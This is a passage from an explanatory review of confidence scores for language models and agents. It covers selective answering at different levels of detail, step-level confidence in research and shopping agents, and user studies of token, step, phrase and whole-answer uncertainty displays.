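so naming the exact day earns 1, the year 0.54, the decade 0.36 and the century 0.18. A wrong answer costs 1 point, and declining earns 0. If the model has a 50% chance of being right about Varga's year and decade of birth, but is certain of the century, its options are:

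| Reply | Chance of being right | Points if right | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 50% | 0.54 | −0.23 |
| The 1930s | 50% | 0.36 | −0.32 |
| The 20th century | 100% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| "I don't know" | none | none | 0 |

Ellinger and Groh tested four models on the births and deaths of well-known people. As a comparison, they reduced all of a model's answers to one fixed level of detail, such as the year, choosing the level that gave the best test result. The table shows average points multiplied by 100:

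| Model | Dates, original | Dates, fixed level | Dates, trained | Places, original | Places, fixed level | Places, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −74 | 3 | 3 | −34 | −8 | 10 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −24 | 15 | 30 | −12 | −4 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20 | 29 | 38 | −19 | −8 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −3 | 30 | 16 | 19 | 19 | 17 |

Many of the original errors came from giving too much detail. Shortening Ministral's dates to just the year raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%. Training matched or beat the best fixed level for the three smaller models, but the fixed level was better for Gemma. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, Gemma also gave wrong answers to many that it had previously declined to answer.

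The answer to each of these questions is a single fact. For long answers, Ellinger and Groh cite two other studies from 2026 that replace doubtful claims with vaguer ones. Conformal factuality could supply a guarantee for such a method. Mohri and Hashimoto tested only the deletion of claims, but their proof covers any procedure that makes an answer progressively less specific until it contains no claims.

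### Claims, steps and whole tasks in the work of agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching the web, reading pages and writing a report. Its confidence could apply to a claim in the report, a step or the whole task.

A verdict on the whole task can hide how an agent succeeds. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, gave six research agents 50 short-answer questions, half of them altered to have no answer. Salesforce's agent had the highest overall accuracy, at 40%. It rejected 80% of the impossible questions but answered none of the others correctly. OpenAI's agent scored lower overall, at 28%, but got 28% right in each group.

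The researchers also examined the agents' intermediate work on these questions and on 50 others that called for reports. They chose many of the questions because other agents had done badly on them, so the rates are higher than in ordinary use. A fabricated claim has no support in anything the agent found, while a misattributed one cites a source that doesn't support it. The fourth column shows the share of the user's requirements that the agent never addressed.

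| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Requirements neglected | Steps that stray from the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 18.8% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 18.4% | 3.1% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 28.5% | 2.2% |

Perplexity's agent fabricated the fewest claims, OpenAI's neglected the fewest requirements, and Gemini's strayed least from the request. The sixth agent, Grok, did not show its planning steps. Checking only claims would miss the neglected requirements, because it doesn't detect what an answer omits.

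Steps matter because later work can build on an early mistake. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors occurred in the first third of the work. This raises L, the loss from accepting an error, for early steps. Suppose a check uses 1 unit of resources, and L is 4 units for an error that affects only its own step and 20 units for an error that four later steps repeat. The agent should then check a step of the first kind when its chance of error is above 25%, and a step of the second kind when it is above 5%.

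Such thresholds require scores that work as probabilities, and agents' stated confidence usually doesn't. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, asked five models to state their confidence at every step of tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.1 completed 32% of the shopping tasks, but its confidence at the last step averaged about 80%. A system that used this confidence to check only tasks with more than a 25% chance of failure would accept a typical task without checking it. The same scores ranked the tasks well, with an AUROC of 0.86, so they could still help a supervisor who has time to review a fixed number of tasks. On tasks that used copies of real websites, however, the AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than chance.

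Combining step scores into a task score creates a further trap. On simulated household tasks, multiplying GPT-5.1's step scores gave an AUROC of 0.91. When Matsnev replaced the scores with random numbers, the AUROC was 0.92, and when he used only 1 divided by the number of steps, it was 0.96. Failed attempts took longer, and a product shrinks with every step, so the result says little about the model's confidence. (Matsnev's formula is a geometric mean, but the near-zero values implied by the random scores fit a plain product.)

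Sometimes the doubtful unit is the user's request. Low confidence in a step can mean that the step is difficult or that the user never specified a color or size, and only in the second case does it help to ask. Matsnev therefore had the models rate separately how incomplete the request was, from 0 to 1, and ask for clarification at 0.5 or above. He removed details from half of the tasks and measured whether the models asked about the right ones:

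| Average F1 over five models | Shopping | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score per step | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One score per step, with earlier scores kept in view | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate scores for the step and the request | 0.46 | 0.68 |

The separate score clearly helped, but an agent that asked about every task would have an F1 of about 0.67, since half of the requests were incomplete. The shopping result is well below that, and the household result equals it. F1 also doesn't measure the burden of interrupting a user. Under the rule at the start of this section, an agent should ask when the chance that it has misunderstood, multiplied by the harm of acting on the misunderstanding, exceeds the burden of the question. It should nearly always ask which of two files to delete, but it may not need to ask about the color of a shirt that the user can return.

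## What people do when they are shown confidence at each unit

Software applies the same rule to every score, but a person may overlook a score, misunderstand it or take it as a reason not to check at all. The unit that leads to the best decisions in a calculation may therefore not be the one that helps a reader. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this with 192 adults in the US who had a university degree and had used language models before. None worked in medicine.

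### Eight medical questions

Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini. The questions were too hard for most people to answer from general knowledge, and the model's answers were right for four and wrong for the other four. Everyone saw the same answers and could follow the links in them or search Google before deciding. One group of 48 saw no confidence information, and three more groups of 48 each saw one of these displays:

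- **Tokens:** a red background behind each word, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability. Participants could set a threshold so that only the most doubtful words stayed red.
- **Steps:** a diagram that linked the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with a percentage based on the model's own estimate.
- **Whole answer:** a bar showing a single percentage stated by the model.

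All three displays showed uncertainty, so a higher number meant more doubt.

| Result | No display | Tokens | Steps | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67.4% | 73.0% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Agreed when the model was right | 82.7% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
| Agreed when the model was wrong | 51.7% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 55.1% |
| Confidence in own answer, from 1 to 5 | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.09 |
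| Correct final answers | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |

The token display raised agreement with the model by almost 6 percentage points, whether the model was right or wrong. The extra correct answers and the extra mistakes therefore roughly cancelled out. (Another set of estimates in the paper puts the rise for wrong answers at 11 points.)

The step display did not change agreement, but people who saw it checked less. They clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those who saw no display, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also reported relying on the model more often. The drop in searches may have done little harm, because most of it came on questions the model got right. With the step display, people searched on 34% of the questions the model got wrong, about the same as the overall rate without a display, and on only 16% of those it got right.

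The score for the whole answer had no significant effect on agreement or checking. Like the step display, it made participants less confident in their own answers.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the study could easily have missed a small difference. Villavicencio and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a doubling of the odds, here a rise in accuracy from 66% to about 79%. The study also compared three displays with the control group on at least ten outcomes, so chance alone would probably make one or two comparisons significant. Six were significant. Chance is unlikely to explain all six, but it could explain any one of them, including the rise in agreement.

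### Differences besides the unit

The three displays differed in their units, the source of their scores and their appearance. The token scores came from the model's probabilities, while the other scores came from the model's own statements. The researchers adjusted the step scores further. One group saw colored words, another a diagram and the third a bar. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that each unit has its own usual methods and that forcing one method on all three would be unrealistic. They also kept the answers identical and checked that the scores did not obviously conflict.

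The experiment therefore shows that three realistic displays affected people differently, but not that the unit caused the differences. The step display, for example, also laid out the model's reasoning as arguments for and against, which alone may have made a search seem unnecessary. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) studied people checking a model's answers against documents and found that explanations written by a language model made participants rely on the answers more and notice fewer of the wrong ones. To isolate the effect of the unit, researchers would have to start from one set of scores, combine them into scores for larger units, and show every version in the same colors.

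The difficulty of the questions may also have hidden a benefit. Some people checked carefully and still chose wrongly, including one who was very confident after searching the web but got only half the answers right. The scores were uncalibrated and came from a model released in 2024, so better scores might have led to different behavior.

None of the groups saw confidence in atomic claims. An earlier experiment, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), tested something similar by coloring individual measurements in answers about cars. When the model wrongly listed a very small cargo space for a large SUV, few people asked a follow-up question if the number was plain, but more did if that number was colored as uncertain.

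### Two ways to highlight the same code

Highlights help more when they mark the actual error. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) varied how tokens were chosen for highlighting, while keeping the unit and display the same. They gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks with flawed solutions by Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on tokens to which Codex had assigned low probability, and one with highlights on tokens that a programmer was likely to edit.

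The researchers identified the tokens in the last group by having six other programmers correct each solution and marking whatever at least four of them changed. Both kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of text, just over 200 characters across the three tasks.

| Result | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a limit of 10 minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
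| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | none | 74% | 35% |
| The same tokens left unchanged without highlights | none | 77% | 54% |
| Usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | none | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting improbable tokens gave programmers no measurable benefit over no highlights. They were significantly faster with edit-based highlights than with probability-based ones, but the advantage of edit-based highlights over no highlights was less certain. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

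The reason is that the two signals marked different tokens. In a task about writing numbers in base 7, the highlights based on edits marked only a stray "0" that made every output wrong, while those based on probability marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return". Codex gives a token a low probability wherever the code could reasonably continue in several ways, such as at the start of a new block or the name of a new variable. Claim-conditioned probability is meant to correct the same problem in prose, where uncertainty about wording looks like uncertainty about facts.

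The edit-based highlights came from people who had already corrected the same code, so they were close to an answer key. A system that had to predict edits in new code would do worse. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training such a system on the edits programmers make to suggested code, but it would miss mistakes that programmers tend to overlook.

Even accurate highlights can't mark missing code. The base 7 solution also failed to handle a special case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers with edit-based highlights removed the "0" and submitted the code without noticing the missing case, as did three of ten with probability-based highlights and two of eleven with none. Several participants said they assumed unhighlighted code was correct. Words without a red background may have similarly reassured people in the medical experiment.

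A study of professional translators suggests that a better signal doesn't always help much. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no highlights, while others saw words highlighted using the translation model's own uncertainty, a trained error detector, or earlier translators' corrections. Highlights based on earlier corrections resemble the edit-based highlights for code, but no type of highlight made translators consistently faster, and most translators did not find the highlights useful.

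The highlights did help with serious errors. Sarti and colleagues had planted 13, such as reversed numbers and negated statements, and translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of them than those without. Only the highlights based on the model's uncertainty marked all 13 in both languages. The researchers measured this uncertainty by how much a word's probability varied when they switched off random parts of the model, not by plain token probability. Each type of highlight had only three translators per language, so individual habits could account for many of the differences.

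### Colored phrases and ratings of trust

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared scores for phrases with scores for single terms in ordinary prose. If one term in a phrase was wrong, the whole phrase got a lower score. In each of two experiments, 104 IBM employees saw a question, a partly false answer and a source text to check it against. The designs colored every part of the answer from red to green, colored only the doubtful parts, or added numbers.

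The two experiments disagreed about which unit was better:

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | No scores | Phrases | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first experiment | 2.63 | 3.25 | 3.54 |
| Trust, second experiment | 2.75 | 3.53 | 3.15 |
| Ease of checking, second experiment | 4.81 | 4.71 | 4.08 |

The answer in the first experiment was about Beyoncé's films and had 10 scored terms. In the second, it was about a medical or workplace question and had 17 or 39 scored terms, which may have been too many to read comfortably. The first experiment also counted "musical comedy" as one term, while the second scored most words separately. Participants preferred phrases in both experiments, and their favorite design colored every phrase. They rated this design easier to check than plain text in the first experiment, but the difference was not significant in the second.

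These ratings don't show whether anyone found more errors, because Do and colleagues did not test that. Trust is also hard to interpret as a measure of success when the answer is partly false. Participants who had already noticed errors trusted the system more once the colors confirmed them, while those who had thought the answer accurate trusted it less. Both reactions are sensible, but the average rose mainly because most participants were in the first group. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025), a study of 148 people, found higher trust when the system hid or obscured the less factual content than when it used other strategies, so a design can raise trust by giving readers less to check.

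### Sentence labels and smaller targets

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first asked 12 people to mark anything doubtful in biographies and in explanations of events and scientific ideas. The participants marked single words, sentences, whole passages and relations between statements. One asked how something observed in 1054 could have been "first detected" in 1968. Either statement might look plausible alone, so scoring the two sentences separately could miss the contradiction.

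The researchers then built U-Lens, a tool that marks doubtful targets of all these sizes, ranks them, explains the possible problem and suggests how to check it. Eighteen people used U-Lens on one text and a simpler display on another. The simpler display labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Participants could make up to five checks on each text before passing it to a teammate.

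| Average result | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on text without an error | 1.75 of 5 | 0.13 of 5 |
| Correct verdicts after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The differences in time and wasted checks were significant, but the difference in verdicts was not. With U-Lens, almost every check was on a real error, yet participants still failed to reach the right verdict more than a quarter of the time. The display mainly helped them find doubtful statements, which is a separate task from establishing whether those statements are false.

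Unlike the medical experiment, this comparison controls for the scorer, because the same trained one rated the sentences and most of the smaller targets. But U-Lens also added rankings, explanations and advice, any of which could have saved time. Participants often credited the ranking, and half said it helped to see which part of a sentence was in doubt. Six of the 18 worried that moving from target to target broke up their reading, and one admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully.

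### One percentage with several meanings

With a single score for the whole answer, people don't have to read it in pieces, but they may not know what the score refers to. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed eight people a chatbot's answers about a medicine, with labels such as "high confidence" or percentages such as 85%. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

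The 80% shown for Varga's biography was the expected share of correct claims. A reader might mistake it for the chance that the whole biography was correct, which was only 13%, and print the text without reading it.

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 people rated a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Confidence labels and percentages slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy the answer seemed, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment measured impressions, so it doesn't show whether a confidence score for the whole answer would lead people to check it.

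The programmers in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study objected on more practical grounds to a mock-up that gave one score for the whole program. With a score of 80% or 90%, they would still have to find the bug, and one said that a low score would make them throw the code away and start again. Not all of them wanted scores for single tokens either, and some suggested scoring a line or a block of code that does one job, which is small enough to check but still has a purpose of its own.
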